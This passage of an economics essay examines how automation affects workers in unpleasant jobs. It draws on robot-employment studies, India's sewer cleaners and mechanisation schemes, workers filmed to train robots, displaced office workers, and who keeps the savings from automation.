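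Suppose employers buy machines to do the children's work instead. They can get as much done as before, so they have no reason to pay the adults more than $40. Each family loses the child's $20, so it needs other work for the child even more than before. The machines remove children from the same jobs as the ban did, but by reducing the demand for labour rather than the supply.

The two can also occur together. Employers who face a shortage of workers may buy machines instead of raising pay, as American tomato growers did after the government excluded Mexican farm workers in 1964. A ban on child labour is therefore less likely to raise adult wages if a cheap machine can do the children's work. But a machine that makes goods cheaper can also increase demand for workers elsewhere, perhaps by enough to outweigh the jobs it eliminates. The model can't be used to determine how often that happens.

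### Robots and local employment

The best-known American evidence suggests that in the decades after 1990, new jobs did not fully replace those lost to robots. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most people live and work. They estimated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries, as Gihleb and colleagues did in studying injuries.

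Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per 1,000 workers reduced the share of the population in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. In a town of 10,000 adults, that would mean 20 fewer people with jobs, and someone who kept a job paying $120 a day would lose about 50 cents a day. A 2017 version of the paper gave ranges of 0.18 to 0.34 points for employment and 0.25% to 0.5% for wages.

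The effect on wages suggests that robots also harmed people they had not replaced, like the street sellers in the example. Areas with many robots after 1990 had not been doing unusually badly before then. Exposure to robots also had little connection with Chinese or Mexican imports, offshoring or spending on other computer equipment, so these probably don't explain the result.

Critics reply that local results don't show that automation has raised unemployment or held down wages nationally. Some blame stagnant American wages mainly on decisions about trade, unions and labour standards. They may well be right about national wages, and robots were still fairly rare in this period. But that is less reassuring to someone whose town lost the jobs, since moving costs money and often means leaving family who help with childcare or rent.

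European results are more mixed. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), by Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, found no effect on total employment in the parts of Germany that used the most robots between 1994 and 2014. Manufacturing lost jobs, but business services gained about as many. Most existing factory workers stayed with their employer, often in a different occupation. Manufacturing employment fell because factories hired fewer young people. German workers have more protection against dismissal than Americans and more say through works councils, which may explain part of the difference.

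In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (2023), James Bessen and colleagues used Dutch firms' records of spending on all kinds of automation. Over the next five years, workers who were at a firm when it automated lost wages totalling about 9% of one year's earnings. Most of the loss came from days without work, since their rates of pay hardly changed. Benefits replaced only part of the loss, and older workers lost more.

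These are averages for formal employees in rich countries, where even someone dismissed without warning can usually claim some financial support. Studies based on payroll records would not include a waste sorter paid in cash. She has less pay to lose than a car worker, but she cannot claim that support and may have no savings to live on while she looks for another job.

### The telephone operators

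Early in the twentieth century, connecting telephone calls by hand at a switchboard was among the most common jobs for American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the national telephone network, which let callers dial for themselves. Because cities changed over at different times, *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) could compare cities that had already automated with cities that had not.

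Automatic telephone switches eliminated most operators' jobs, but young women who reached working age afterwards were as likely to have a job as earlier groups had been. More of them did moderately skilled office work or less skilled service work, including some new kinds of job.

The existing operators did worse. Ten years after automation, they were more likely to have stopped working or to be in a lower-paid occupation. Feigenbaum and Gross found this by tracing individual women from one census to the next, using links from genealogical research because many women changed their surname when they married.

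Broadstreet's *Adjusting to Automation*, a summary of the research, explains that the study compared the operators with other working women of the same age and background from the same neighbourhood. This matters because many women of the period left paid work when they married or had children. Some operators who stopped working would have done so without automation, which limits the size of the effect. But operating a switchboard was one of the few jobs that a woman could turn into a career, and those who had hoped to do so could lose a great deal.

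The result resembles the version of the plant example in which the new jobs go to other people. The employment rate of young women shows that the cities adjusted well for that group, but it doesn't show what happened to a thirty-year-old operator who ended up in a laundry.

In the German factories, by contrast, existing workers mostly stayed with their employer, and young people missed out on jobs. The difference probably depends largely on what work the employer still needed done. A car factory with welding robots has plenty of work for people who know the factory, whereas an automatic telephone exchange needs very few operators. A sorting plant that automates its whole line is more like the exchange.

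Switchboard work was monotonous, but it was a fairly good job for a woman at the time, so most of those who lost it had not been at the bottom of the labour market. The later service jobs were not necessarily more pleasant, and employment figures can't show whether the women who took them had any more freedom to refuse bad work than the operators had.

### Who cleans India's sewers

In India, governments have promised to replace sewer cleaners with machines and find the workers a better living. People still climb into sewers and septic tanks to clear them by hand, and the gases can suffocate them before anyone can pull them out. According to Scroll.in's *Delhi is trying to end manual scavenging by using sewer cleaning machines*, most people who clear human waste by hand are Valmikis, a community within the Dalit castes. Many families have done this work for generations.

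Contractors do much of the hiring. Azad Mehra, a union leader and field assistant at Delhi's water board, told Niyogi (2026), in *Manual scavengers in Delhi remain trapped despite safety schemes and mechanisation push*, that the board had not hired permanent sanitation workers in more than two decades. He believes that using contractors lets the board avoid responsibility and paying the minimum wage. If workers are paid less than the minimum wage, their work is forced labour under the Supreme Court's 1982 ruling.

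India first outlawed manual scavenging, the removal of human excrement by hand, in 1993. A stronger Act came into force on 6 December 2013, according to Odisha Diary's *332 Sanitation Worker Deaths Reported in 18 States, UTs* (2026). The new law also covered sewers and septic tanks, and required officials to identify the workers and help them into other occupations. But Civilsdaily's *Centre set to expand mechanised sanitation scheme to rural India* explains that cleaning a sewer is legal if workers have machines and the prescribed safety equipment. The local authorities that must enforce these rules are often the employers.

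According to government figures in Outlook India's *India's Sewer Death Crisis* (2026), 498 people died cleaning sewers and septic tanks between January 2019 and June 2026. The government maintained that none of these deaths resulted from manual scavenging, because it counts them as deaths from hazardous cleaning, a separate legal category.

Recorded deaths fell from 132 in 2019 to 34 in 2020, rose to 88 in 2022, then fell each year to 47 in 2025. Machines and protective equipment may have contributed to the recent fall, but the count is too unreliable to be sure. The government recorded 16 deaths in the first half of 2026, while a survey by a Dalit and Adivasi rights group found more than 55 in five months (Bhoomi, 2026, *55 dead in five months*).

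By October 2026, the National Commission for Safai Karamcharis, a government body for sanitation workers, had recorded 31 deaths from sewer and septic tank cleaning that year. Pandey (2026), in *31 Sewer And Septic Tank Cleaning Deaths Reported In 2026*, reports that families had received full compensation in only nine of these cases. The commission lists full payment in 677 of the 773 deaths since 2016, so compensation often does arrive later, but a family that depended on the dead man's wage may wait months for it.

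### Robots and their operators

Bandicoot, a robot made by the Kerala company Genrobotics, can clear a manhole without anyone going inside. It has a robotic arm to lift out solid waste, a water jet for blockages, and cameras and gas sensors. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) classes this kind of cleaning as work that people should not do at all, so that safety justifies automating it whatever the cost.

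City governments have not always acted on that principle. Bandicoot could cost up to $50,000 when it was new, according to WGBH's *A robot might take his job and that's good news* (2019). A critic interviewed for the report said municipalities used cheap labour instead. The waste-sorting plant kept its sorters for the same reason.

Genrobotics has long said that its robots will not put people out of work. In *Ending Manual Scavenging in India*, the company claims that wherever it supplies a robot, people who used to enter manholes now train to operate it. *The AI-Powered Robot Can Clean 12 Manholes in 8 Hours*, published by NITI Aayog on an official Indian website, reports that more than 3,000 sanitation workers have been trained to use the company's Bandicoot robot.

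That would be an improvement for those who got the jobs, but the same web page suggests that most workers could not. It compares the robot's eight-hour day with more than 12 people working for over two days, or at least 24 worker-days. If three people operate the robot, each does the work of about eight people. The other workers would be needed only if cities cleaned their sewers much more often. Some cities might do so, since regular cleaning prevents floods, but they are unlikely to clean eight times as often.

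The training figure also doesn't show how many people changed jobs. Some of the 3,000 trainees may never have entered a manhole, and others may have gone back to their old work after the course. Ravindran and colleagues also treat robot operation as a new role for sanitation workers, but there is no verified count of how many have moved into it.

### Delhi's machine owners

In February 2019 Delhi tried to let some of the people harmed by manual sewer cleaning own the machines that replaced it. The city launched 200 small trucks that clear pipes with water jets, rotating rods and a mechanical claw. The Hindu reported at the launch that the trucks would go to relatives of people who had died in sewers or septic tanks, to workers still cleaning by hand and to members of the Scheduled Castes, the official term for Dalit groups.

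Each machine cost 4 million rupees, then roughly $56,000. Its new owner had to pay a tenth upfront and borrow the rest from a state-owned bank at 11.1% interest over five years. The water board paid by the metre of pipe cleaned. A company hired the crews, ran the trucks and took 5% of the bills. Its managing director was also a leader of the Dalit business association that had promoted the scheme and helped find the owners.

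Two years later, 189 machines were operating. Scroll.in reports that eight of the owners had lost a relative to the work and 48 were sanitation workers. Most of the others simply belonged to the Scheduled Castes. Bezwada Wilson, who founded the sanitation workers' movement Safai Karmachari Andolan, said this was predictable because the people who clean septic tanks are too poor to pay the deposit and would be frightened of such a large loan. He thought the government should buy the machines. An engineer at the water board answered that officials would then be accused of favouritism in choosing who received them.

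A machine brought in between 225,000 and 250,000 rupees a month. Loan payments took 80,000 of this, and wages for the three-person crew took another 50,000. After fuel, repairs, taxes and fees, the owner was supposed to get 30,000 to 40,000 rupees, about twice as much as each crew member, without having to work on the truck. The owner's share should also have risen once the loan was repaid, if the machine lasted that long.

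The first owners' incomes were less reliable than this suggests. Gurmeet Kaur, whose husband died cleaning a tank in 2017, had received six payments totalling 575,000 rupees since about mid-2019. Ajay Kumar, who had lost his brother, had received about 400,000, no more than the deposit. Preeti, a young widow, had received 190,000. Part of the shortfall was due to the pandemic, which had interrupted payments for several months. Kumar complained that he couldn't tell where the money went.

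Even so, Kaur had an income from a machine that did the kind of work that killed her husband. This is close to what Wilde had in mind, though Kaur shared ownership with a bank rather than with everyone. The income gave her a better fallback than a dismissed sorter would have.

Very few people could benefit this way. The scheme could support 200 owners and at most 600 crew members, while Safai Karmachari Andolan estimated that Delhi had 30,000 sanitation workers. Some unpleasant work also remained. Crews shovelled sludge from the drains by hand and turned a heavy hose for 15 minutes at a time. When a blockage was too solid for their machine, they had to call a more powerful one.

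In the two years after the launch, 20 people died cleaning sewers and septic tanks in Delhi, according to the movement's records. Thirteen of them died in septic tanks, which the trucks did not serve. The tanks' private owners often hire someone informally to empty them, so a worker who lost a job in the public sewers could have found similar work there, with even less supervision. Nobody has shown how often this happened.

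### What the workers live on now

In 2023 the national government started a larger programme, the National Action for Mechanised Sanitation Ecosystem (NAMASTE). Its officials register sewer and septic-tank workers, train them and give them protective equipment. The programme also funds emergency cleaning units and subsidises workers who want to buy a cleaning vehicle and start a business.

The NAMASTE scheme has delivered much more equipment than new livelihoods. By April 2026 it had registered more than 90,000 workers and given protective kits to 87,037 of them, according to News On AIR's *NAMASTE Scheme achieves milestone in advancing dignity and safety of sanitation workers* (2026). More than 76,000 had health insurance. By the end of March, officials had approved only 810 workers for the subsidy, and Civilsdaily reports that just 147 had received it.

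IASPoint gives a higher figure of 983 workers, who received subsidies for 364 vehicles. The two counts may cover different periods or parts of the programme. Even the higher count is about 1% of registered workers.

A mask and an insurance card can save a worker's life or keep an illness from ruining the family. But like better ventilation at the sorting plant, they improve the job without giving the worker another way to earn a living. The subsidy could help the worker start a business, but it covers at most half the cost, so the worker must borrow or save the rest. The National Commission for Scheduled Castes has complained repeatedly that officials reject too many applications. In November 2025 the government increased the subsidy to encourage more workers to apply, and it has since proposed extending the programme to villages.

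The ministry's annual report for 2025–26 emphasizes how many people have registered rather than how many have found another occupation. Most registered workers have probably not been replaced by machines. No public data track the same workers after they leave sewer work, so it is impossible to say whether those who were replaced now earn more or less, or how many went back to cleaning tanks by hand.

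Jony has cleaned Delhi's drains for about ten years. He told Niyogi that he was close to losing most of his sense of smell, and that if he refused to go down, someone else would go instead. He could do manual work in factories near Ghazipur, but the hours are longer and the pay is much lower. A machine that took over his job would protect his health, but unless he got a place on its crew, he would probably have to take the factory work.

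## Where the pressure to take bad work can reappear

Some critics expect automation to push most displaced workers into other bad jobs, as it might push Delhi's drain cleaners into factories. In their view, economic compulsion moves to another job, country or group of workers, and the total hardly changes.

To show that the pressure has moved to other work, a researcher would have to find people with little to fall back on entering other unpleasant jobs in similar numbers, or on worse terms. Growth in bad jobs elsewhere isn't enough evidence. Suppose machines replace 100 laundry workers, and care agencies in the same town hire 100 people the following year. If the new carers are the former laundry workers on lower pay, the pressure has moved, but if they left worse jobs because the agencies had raised wages, it has fallen. Pay helps to distinguish the two cases because it tends to fall when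 displaced workers crowd into an occupation and rise when employers compete for staff.

### Work behind the machines

AI systems often depend on people their users never see. Data labellers mark up examples for a system to learn from, for instance by outlining each pedestrian in a photograph. Content moderators look at violent or sexual material and decide whether it breaks a website's rules. Remote operators take over when a robot gets stuck. Most of this work needs little more than a computer and an internet connection, so companies can send it to places where people have few alternatives.

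Some of this work is clearly unpleasant. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that workers in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for reading and labelling descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture. Their employer, Sama, had a contract with OpenAI, which needed the labels to build a filter for ChatGPT. About three dozen people did the work, and the filter protects far more people than that from such text. Protecting them is a good reason to have someone do the work, but it doesn't justify paying the workers so little.

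The *Guardian* reported in December 2024 that a psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi. They were suing Facebook's owner, so they may not be typical of moderators.

Advertised rates can also overstate what people earn. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study in which online platform workers in the Global South spent an average of 22.7 hours a week on the platform but were paid for only 14.8. At that ratio, a task advertised at $3 an hour would pay about $2 for each hour spent.

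The newest work of this kind requires manual workers to record themselves. Developers of humanoid robots want egocentric data, meaning video from head-mounted cameras, because it shows how people handle cloth, tools and food. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands of Indian factory workers have worn cameras for this purpose.

Geekweek's *Szkolą roboty za 1 euro na godzinę. Potem maszyny zabiorą im pracę*, a Polish report from July 2026, explains that a factory adds one euro to workers' normal pay for each hour of recording to train robots. The headline mentions only the one euro an hour. Workers said they constantly feared that managers would spot every mistake.

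Other workers get nothing extra. In October 2026, NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* described a textile factory in the southern Indian city of Karur, where Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons for $90 a month. She works from about nine to six, six days a week, so she earns less than 40 cents an hour. A supplement of one euro would have more than doubled her hourly pay. She was wearing a camera for the third time and learned what it was for only when the reporter told her.

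People who record themselves at home or in their own shops can earn much more. A housewife in Chennai told AFP, in a report carried by Hürriyet Daily News, that she earned 250 rupees, just over two dollars, for an hour of video of herself doing housework, and she wondered who else would pay that. Her rate is more than five times what Kirubakaran earns in an hour. In Newslaundry's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026), a tailor who had agreed to film her work knew that a robot might one day do it. She said this didn't feel okay, but she was getting paid for it now.

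Filming gives the housewife an extra way to earn money, which improves her fallback for as long as it lasts. Kirubakaran gained no extra option, because the camera became part of a job she already needed, and she still has to pack the aprons.

The cameras can also make an existing job harder long before robots arrive. Scroll interviewed workers who had worn them at a garment factory in Gurugram, near Delhi. Most were migrants from villages in Bihar or West Bengal, and they were Muslims, Dalits or members of other disadvantaged castes. They worked 12-hour shifts and said nobody had asked for their consent. The camera company, Egolab, offered factory owners a free analysis of how staff used their time. In a sample report, it estimated that idleness cost about 33,000 rupees a day and listed chatting with colleagues as a large part of that.

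The workers resisted the filming. The Wire republished an investigation by openDemocracy, which spoke to 20 people at this factory and a smaller one nearby. They received only a carton of mango drink for two weeks of filming. Some opened the cameras and watched the recordings on their phones. Many kept taking the headsets off, which made the footage useless, and a manager said that no one had worn the device for a full shift. Strikes in the area won a 35% rise in the minimum wage at about the same time, and both factories dropped the trial. The workers had few good alternatives and still needed the jobs, but they were able to refuse a new demand because they did so together.

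Robots are also unlikely to replace these workers soon. Ravi Shankar, who runs the company collecting the footage in Karur, and Astha Kapoor, a researcher who criticizes the practice, both told NPR they think robots will cost more than people in India. Shankar says his Indian clients want robots for jobs they can't fill, such as tapping rubber trees, dusting remote solar panels and removing the stems from chillies. People must already have enough alternatives to turn those jobs down. If employers compare the cost of robots with wages, as they usually do, the footage will first help replace better-paid workers in other countries.

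The work behind the machines also employs few people compared with the number whose jobs automation might remove. BriefTea's *Indian workers film daily tasks to train AI robots*, a summary of BBC reporting from October 2026, puts the number of Indians paid to film themselves in the hundreds of thousands. That is well under 1% of India's about 490 million informal workers. The recording work may also be temporary, since developers will want less footage of people folding towels once robots can fold them reliably.

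### Servants, cleaners and carers

Machines can make some people rich enough to hire others as servants. In *Capital*, Marx argued that machinery had made industry so productive that the rich could employ more and more of the working class in their houses. He cited the 1861 census of England and Wales, which counted 1,208,648 servants, slightly more than the 1,208,442 people who worked in textile factories and mines combined. He called the servants modern domestic slaves.

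Marx's figures show that mechanised industry could exist alongside an enormous servant class, but not that it produced that class. Employment in cotton mills had grown during the 1850s, and many servants were country girls who had never worked in a factory.

The French philosopher André Gorz argued in *Critique of Economic Reason* (1988) that automation reduces the amount of work an economy needs, but employers don't share the saving equally. Some people keep well-paid full-time jobs, while others lose theirs or can find only occasional work. Those with full-time jobs have money but little time, so they pay the others to clean, cook and run errands. Gorz objected especially to cases where the servant spends as long on a chore as the customer would have, because society then saves no time and the customer gains free time only at the servant's expense.

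A lawyer who takes home $60 an hour can buy four hours of cleaning at $15 an hour with one hour's work. If she and the cleaner both took home $30 an hour, she would have to work an hour to avoid an hour's cleaning, and she might as well do it herself. The arrangement therefore depends on unequal pay. Gorz wanted to shorten everyone's working hours so that they all had time for their own chores.

His argument applies less well to care. Someone with dementia doesn't hire a carer to gain free time, and many people who need care are not rich. Medicaid, the US public health programme for people with low incomes, pays for much of the country's home care.

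*The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs and the Polarization of the US Labor Market* (2013), by David Autor and David Dorn, provides the best-known modern evidence. They defined service jobs as jobs that involve helping or caring for others, including cleaning, serving food, guarding buildings and looking after children. The share of American working hours spent in these jobs rose by about 30% between 1980 and 2005. Among people with no education beyond high school, it rose from about 13% to 20%.

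Autor and Dorn attribute the growth to computers, which took over routine tasks such as bookkeeping and repetitive assembly but couldn't do work like cleaning hotel rooms. This made goods cheaper, and people spent part of what they saved on services. The local evidence fits this account, since areas that had depended most on routine work adopted more computers, and more of their less-educated workers ended up in service jobs.

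This partly supports the critics. Automation seems to have moved people into low-paid work that many would rather avoid, but there is less evidence that it worsened the terms of that work. Among workers without a college education, hourly pay in service jobs rose by about 11% after inflation, faster than in other low-skilled occupations. If displaced workers had simply been crowding into these jobs, pay would probably have fallen. But pay was still low, and a bookkeeper who became a cleaner could end up much worse off even while cleaners' wages were rising.

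*Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025), by David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers, found that growth in low-paid service jobs had stalled and that employment was moving towards highly paid occupations. Home care is an exception. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of home health and personal care aides to grow by 17% between 2024 and 2034. Their median pay was $34,900 a year in 2024. An ageing population accounts for much of this growth, so the growth would probably happen even if automation stopped.

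### Export jobs in poorer countries

Poorer countries often sell goods to richer ones because their workers cost less. Robots in a rich country can remove that advantage, and workers thousands of miles away may lose their jobs as a result.

Marius Faber looked for this effect in Mexico in *Robots and Reshoring* (2020). He compared areas by how much their exports depended on American industries that were installing robots. Between 1990 and 2015, employment did worse in the more exposed areas, especially for less-educated machine operators in factories. These areas also exported less and had fewer exporting plants, which suggests that the jobs disappeared because American companies no longer needed the goods.

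Erhan Artuc, Luc Christiaensen and Hernan Winkler found less harm in another study of Mexico, *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* (2019), which examined exports between 2004 and 2014. They estimated that an extra robot per 1,000 American workers, about twice the actual increase in that period, reduced the growth of exports per worker to the United States by 6.7% but did not reduce total wage employment in the exposed areas. Manufacturing jobs declined where local occupations were easy to automate, but increased elsewhere.

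Robots can also increase trade with poorer countries. Katherine Stapleton and Michael Webb found in *Automation, Trade and Multinational Activity* (2020) that Spanish companies that adopted robots bought more from lower-income countries. A company that becomes more productive can sell more, so it may need more foreign parts even if it starts making some of the parts it used to import. The overall effect on poorer countries is therefore uncertain, although Faber's results are good evidence that particular towns can end up worse off.

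Mexico has no national unemployment insurance, and more than half of its workers have informal jobs. A dismissed machine operator may have to sell food in the street or work for a small firm that pays no social security contributions. These studies compare places rather than follow individual workers, so they can't show how often dismissed workers took such work. If many did, robots that protected Americans from injury may have pushed some Mexicans into worse jobs.

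### Office workers looking for other jobs

Large language models can do more office work than manual work, so dirty jobs may outlast many clean ones. In *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, computing professionals and technicians have the highest exposure to generative AI, followed by legal, social and cultural professionals. Refuse workers and food preparation assistants have the lowest. In an analysis of American jobs, Anthropic found that workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47% more on average than workers with no exposure, such as cooks and dishwashers.

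If people who lose office jobs move into manual work, employers may prefer them to the workers already doing it. Cleaners and kitchen staff could then find it harder to get other jobs and riskier to quit, even though no machine can do their work.

Earlier technological changes pushed some people into worse jobs. Fortune (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs analysis of 40 years of American data. People who lost jobs in occupations disrupted by technology took about a month longer to find work than other people who lost jobs, and their pay fell by over 3% more. They tended to move into more routine jobs that needed fewer analytical and social skills. Brookings' *Robotization and occupational mobility* (2026) reports that Americans became less likely to change occupation between 2000 and 2015, and that moves to better-paid occupations declined more than moves to worse-paid ones.

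Call centres provide some of the best recent evidence about where workers move. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, global call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries studied, only 10.8% of the workers who moved went into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

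Those workers mostly moved from one desk job to a worse one. Some of the remaining two-fifths may have gone into manual work, but Revelio relies heavily on online professional profiles, which cleaners and street sellers have little reason to update. The figures also include people who left by choice. Still, few of the moves led to the office jobs that were growing, which was a bad sign for call-centre workers.

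In the Philippines, by contrast, call-centre employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to industry figures quoted by Fortune. Unemployment there also fell. Revelio found that the worldwide decline had begun in high-income countries, so AI may have reduced the total number of these jobs while companies continued to send more of the remaining ones to the Philippines.

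Song, Brand and colleagues, in *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, studied Americans who changed occupation between 2018 and 2024. They used government forecasts to divide occupations with high exposure to AI into growing, stable and declining ones. About 38% of people who left a declining occupation moved to another declining one, and about 28% moved to a growing one. People who moved between declining occupations had an estimated 30% chance of reaching one with median pay at least 5% higher.

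The study's most quoted result is that workers leaving declining occupations are 5.2 times more likely to enter another declining occupation than a growing one. The raw shares, 38% and 28%, are much closer. The 5.2 figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the size of each occupation and uses people leaving stable occupations as a benchmark. Song and colleagues also found that people leaving declining occupations were more likely to move up (about 41%) than those leaving stable ones (34%) or growing ones (31%). So some workers get stuck, but "trap" is too strong a word for the group as a whole. Declining occupations also aren't necessarily unpleasant. For example, typing is declining, while home care, which strains the back much more, is growing.

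Savings affect who has to accept a bad job. Brookings cites research showing that people with more cash take longer to find work after losing a job but find jobs that suit them better, while those with little wealth have to take lower-quality jobs. A dismissed lawyer with a year's savings and a dismissed receptionist with none may have been equally exposed to AI, but only the receptionist has to take the first job that comes up. Manning and Aguirre (2026) estimate in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* that 6.1 million American workers, most of them in clerical and administrative jobs, are both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt.

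Older workers may also struggle. Geoffrey Sanzenbacher of Boston College found that Americans aged 55 and over in occupations exposed to AI had been leaving work more often since ChatGPT appeared. According to The Next Web's *AI is ending older workers' careers early*, the increase was in unemployment rather than retirement, so these people still wanted jobs.

Office workers do not appear to have moved into manual jobs in large numbers yet. American employers have mainly responded to AI by hiring fewer people. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that since the introduction of large language models, job-finding and job-switching rates had fallen more for workers highly exposed to AI than for other groups. Their rate of job loss had changed little by comparison, and hiring had recently shown signs of recovery.

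National employment totals don't show whether people who leave white-collar jobs move into other kinds of work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment in the United States had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have reduced white-collar employment. Brookings notes research in which job advertisements for occupations exposed to AI began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

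Slow hiring makes this route especially hard to measure. A young woman who would have become an office assistant in 2019 may now start work in a restaurant kitchen instead. She has never lost an office job, so she doesn't appear in any study of displaced workers. Some people also end up training AI models. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes freelance journalists who took such jobs while AI was adding to their difficulties.

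Forecasts suggest larger movements of workers than researchers have measured so far. *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), forecasts that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations (range 6–16 million) will need new ones over the next decade. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the two lowest-paid fifths of the labour market, while about 60% of the growing employment is in the two highest-paid fifths. But only one worker in seven could change occupation with little or no retraining, and about 85% of growing jobs require a credential, so workers who can't enter the better jobs may still have to take bad work.

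Seegmiller, one of the economists behind another forecast, expects manual jobs to make up a larger share of the remaining work. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* explains that this doesn't mean there will be more manual jobs. If office employment shrinks and manual employment stays the same, the manual share rises even though nobody has moved into manual work.

### When drudgery declined and did not return

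The servant workforce that Marx counted did eventually shrink. Domestic service still employed about a quarter of working women in Britain in 1931, but only about a tenth in 1951. Many middle-class families had to manage without a maid before they owned a washing machine or vacuum cleaner, because the maids had found other jobs. The machines later made it easier to manage.

Events after the two world wars show how much those other jobs mattered. Women who had made shells and driven trams during the First World War lost those jobs when it ended, and many did not want to become servants. Labour exchanges could stop a woman's unemployment benefit if she refused a job as a servant, and many women went back to service. After the Second World War, Britain had very low unemployment for more than two decades. Shops, offices and factories competed for women workers, and live-in domestic service never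 recovered.

Black women in the United States went through an even larger change. In 1940, about 60% of those in paid work were domestic servants. That share fell to about 45% in 1944, when war factories were short of workers, and to about 2% by the late 1990s. Home appliances became much more common over these decades, but Black women also gained more schooling, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 made it illegal for employers to turn them away because of their race, and Congress extended the minimum wage to most household workers in 1974.

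The sociologist Evelyn Nakano Glenn argued in *From Servitude to Service Work* (1992) that women from racial minorities had moved from cleaning and caring in private houses to doing much the same work in hospitals, hotels and nursing homes. Those jobs were often hard and badly paid. But as domestic service declined, many more Black women went into offices, teaching and other work that had been closed to their mothers.

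Autor and Dorn also report that low-paid service work's share of American working hours was flat or falling in the three decades before 1980. Tractors and cotton harvesters were eliminating huge numbers of farm jobs in that period, but factories and offices were growing, unions were strong, and each generation stayed at school longer than the last. People who left farming therefore had alternatives to service work, though many Black farm workers from the South moved to cities that soon began to lose their factories.

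More recently, the position of low-paid workers improved without automation. After the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic, American restaurants, shops and warehouses struggled to find staff. In *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found that low-paid workers, especially young people without degrees, changed jobs more often and that their wages rose quickly. This reversed roughly a third of the growth since 1980 in the gap between high and low wages. Many of these workers still did unpleasant work, but they could use other job offers to get better terms.

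According to Ahn and Carollo, the number of vacancies per job seeker had largely returned to its pre-pandemic level by 2026 for workers with low exposure to AI, but had been below that level since 2023 for highly exposed workers. Manual workers have therefore kept some of their bargaining power so far, but they could lose it if many office workers started applying for manual jobs.

Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three American presidents, wants governments to prevent this by maintaining full employment. Irwin and Brown report that he would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, because workers with several offers can demand better wages and conditions. Caregiving is often exhausting and badly paid, so the plan could create more of the work that people take only out of need. That would depend on whether the new carers could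 get other jobs and whether the government paid enough to attract people who already had other jobs.

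## Who receives the money that automation saves

What employers save by automating could fund plans to help the workers they replace, such as Sperling's public jobs, but the savings may be far less than the wages those workers lose. At the waste-sorting plant, 100 sorters each earned $95 a day, and the machines that replace them cost $80 a day for each sorter replaced. The plant saves $15 per sorter, or $1,500 a day, while the sorters lose $9,500 a day in wages. The other $8,000 goes to the machines' supplier, whose daily fee includes power and repairs.

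The supplier spends much of the $8,000 on engineers' and mechanics' wages, steel, electricity, and loan interest. The people who receive this money gain from the machines, but most of them probably live elsewhere.

### What decides the split

The plant's owner receives the $1,500 a day first, and keeps it if the town pays a fixed fee for sorting and no other company could take over the contract. If several plants with the same machines compete for the contract, they will bid the fee down until the town has most of the saving. In a town with 10,000 adults, the full saving is 15 cents a day per adult.

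The supplier can take part of the saving too. If no other company makes such machines, it could raise its charge from $80 to almost $90 per worker-day and get about $1,000 of the $1,500. Above $90, the plant would do better to keep the sorters and cut their pay to the least they will accept. Competition between suppliers leaves more of the saving for the plant or its customers.

The few people who run the machines may get a rise, especially if they could stop the whole plant by walking out. In *Who Profits from Patents?* (2019), Patrick Kline and colleagues studied how American companies share this kind of gain, and estimated that workers received about 30 cents of each extra dollar from a valuable patent. Most of that money went to men and to people in the top half of the company's pay scale. The likely reason is that companies share gains with people who, unlike waste sorters, would be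 expensive to replace.

The government's share depends on who gets the saving. If it taxes profits at 25%, it collects $375 a day when the owner keeps the whole saving, but nothing when competition has forced the owner to pass it all on to customers. It also loses any tax it used to collect on the sorters' wages.

### Compensating the sorters

Suppose a law makes the plant give the whole $1,500 to the 100 people it dismissed, whether or not they find other work. No new jobs have appeared, so each worker earns $40 a day on the street and, with a $15 share of the money, has $55. The old job paid $95, but because it was dirty, it was worth about as much to each worker as $52.78 from clean work. Each worker is therefore slightly better off than before the machines came.

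But employers can hire her for another unpleasant job more cheaply than before. She will take one if it brings her total income to 1.8 times $55, which is $99. She already has $15 of that, so the employer needs to pay only the rest:

reservation wage = 1.8 × ($40 + $15) − $15 = $84

Before the machines, she would have turned down anything under $90. The $15 a day in compensation makes her as well off as she was then, but she is still less able to refuse low pay. Raising her reservation wage back to $90 would take $22.50 a day. For all 100 sorters that is $2,250 a day, which is more than the plant saves.

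The 400 other street sellers are still each $10 a day poorer, and making up their loss would cost another $4,000 a day. Added to the roughly $1,280 needed to restore the sorters' welfare, the total is about $5,280. The plant's savings could cover this only if the machines cost less than about $42 per worker-day.

Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that replace people but save little money "so-so" technologies. The plant's machines are a good example. They save an employer enough to be worth buying, but create too little new wealth to compensate everyone they harm. A machine that saved much more would make compensation easier, even though it replaced just as many workers.

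### Cheaper goods and growth

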